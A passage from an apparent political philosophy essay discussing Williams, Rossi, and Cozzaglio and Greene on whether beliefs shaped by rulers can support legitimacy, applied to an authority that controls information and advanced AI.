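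A defender of the authority can reply that all political belief is partly taught. Democracies teach children to value elections, but few people conclude that this makes adult support for democracy worthless. Williams himself writes that our political convictions come from earlier historical conditions and an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests, and that this is no reason to abandon them.

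Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, discusses a stronger version of this reply, by Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene. They argue that, on Weber's view, rulers can bring about people's acceptance of their rule and still be legitimate, provided that people see their power as matching the community's values. Williams wanted to derive legitimacy from the nature of politics without assuming a morality prior to it. Cozzaglio and Greene think simply calling it wrong for power to shape belief would bring such a morality back in.

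Rossi answers that the problem is reliability. Rulers who shape people's beliefs about their own rule are judges in their own case. A child taught that "father knows best" in a family where the father has all the power has no good evidence that it is true. The father may know best, but he would have taught the same lesson if he did not. On this view, taught beliefs can be justified, but those taught by people who benefit from them need an independent check.

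Democratic schooling meets this standard only partly, since governments set many of the lessons. But pupils also hear from opposition parties, hostile newspapers and sceptical relatives, and voters can remove the government. Belief in an authority with advanced AI could have similar safeguards if critics could reach the same people with comparable AI and independent inspectors could check the authority's claims. A3 and A4 assume that the authority controls information and has better AI than its critics. If it gave up those advantages, its support would more plausibly be genuine consent but would also be easier to lose.
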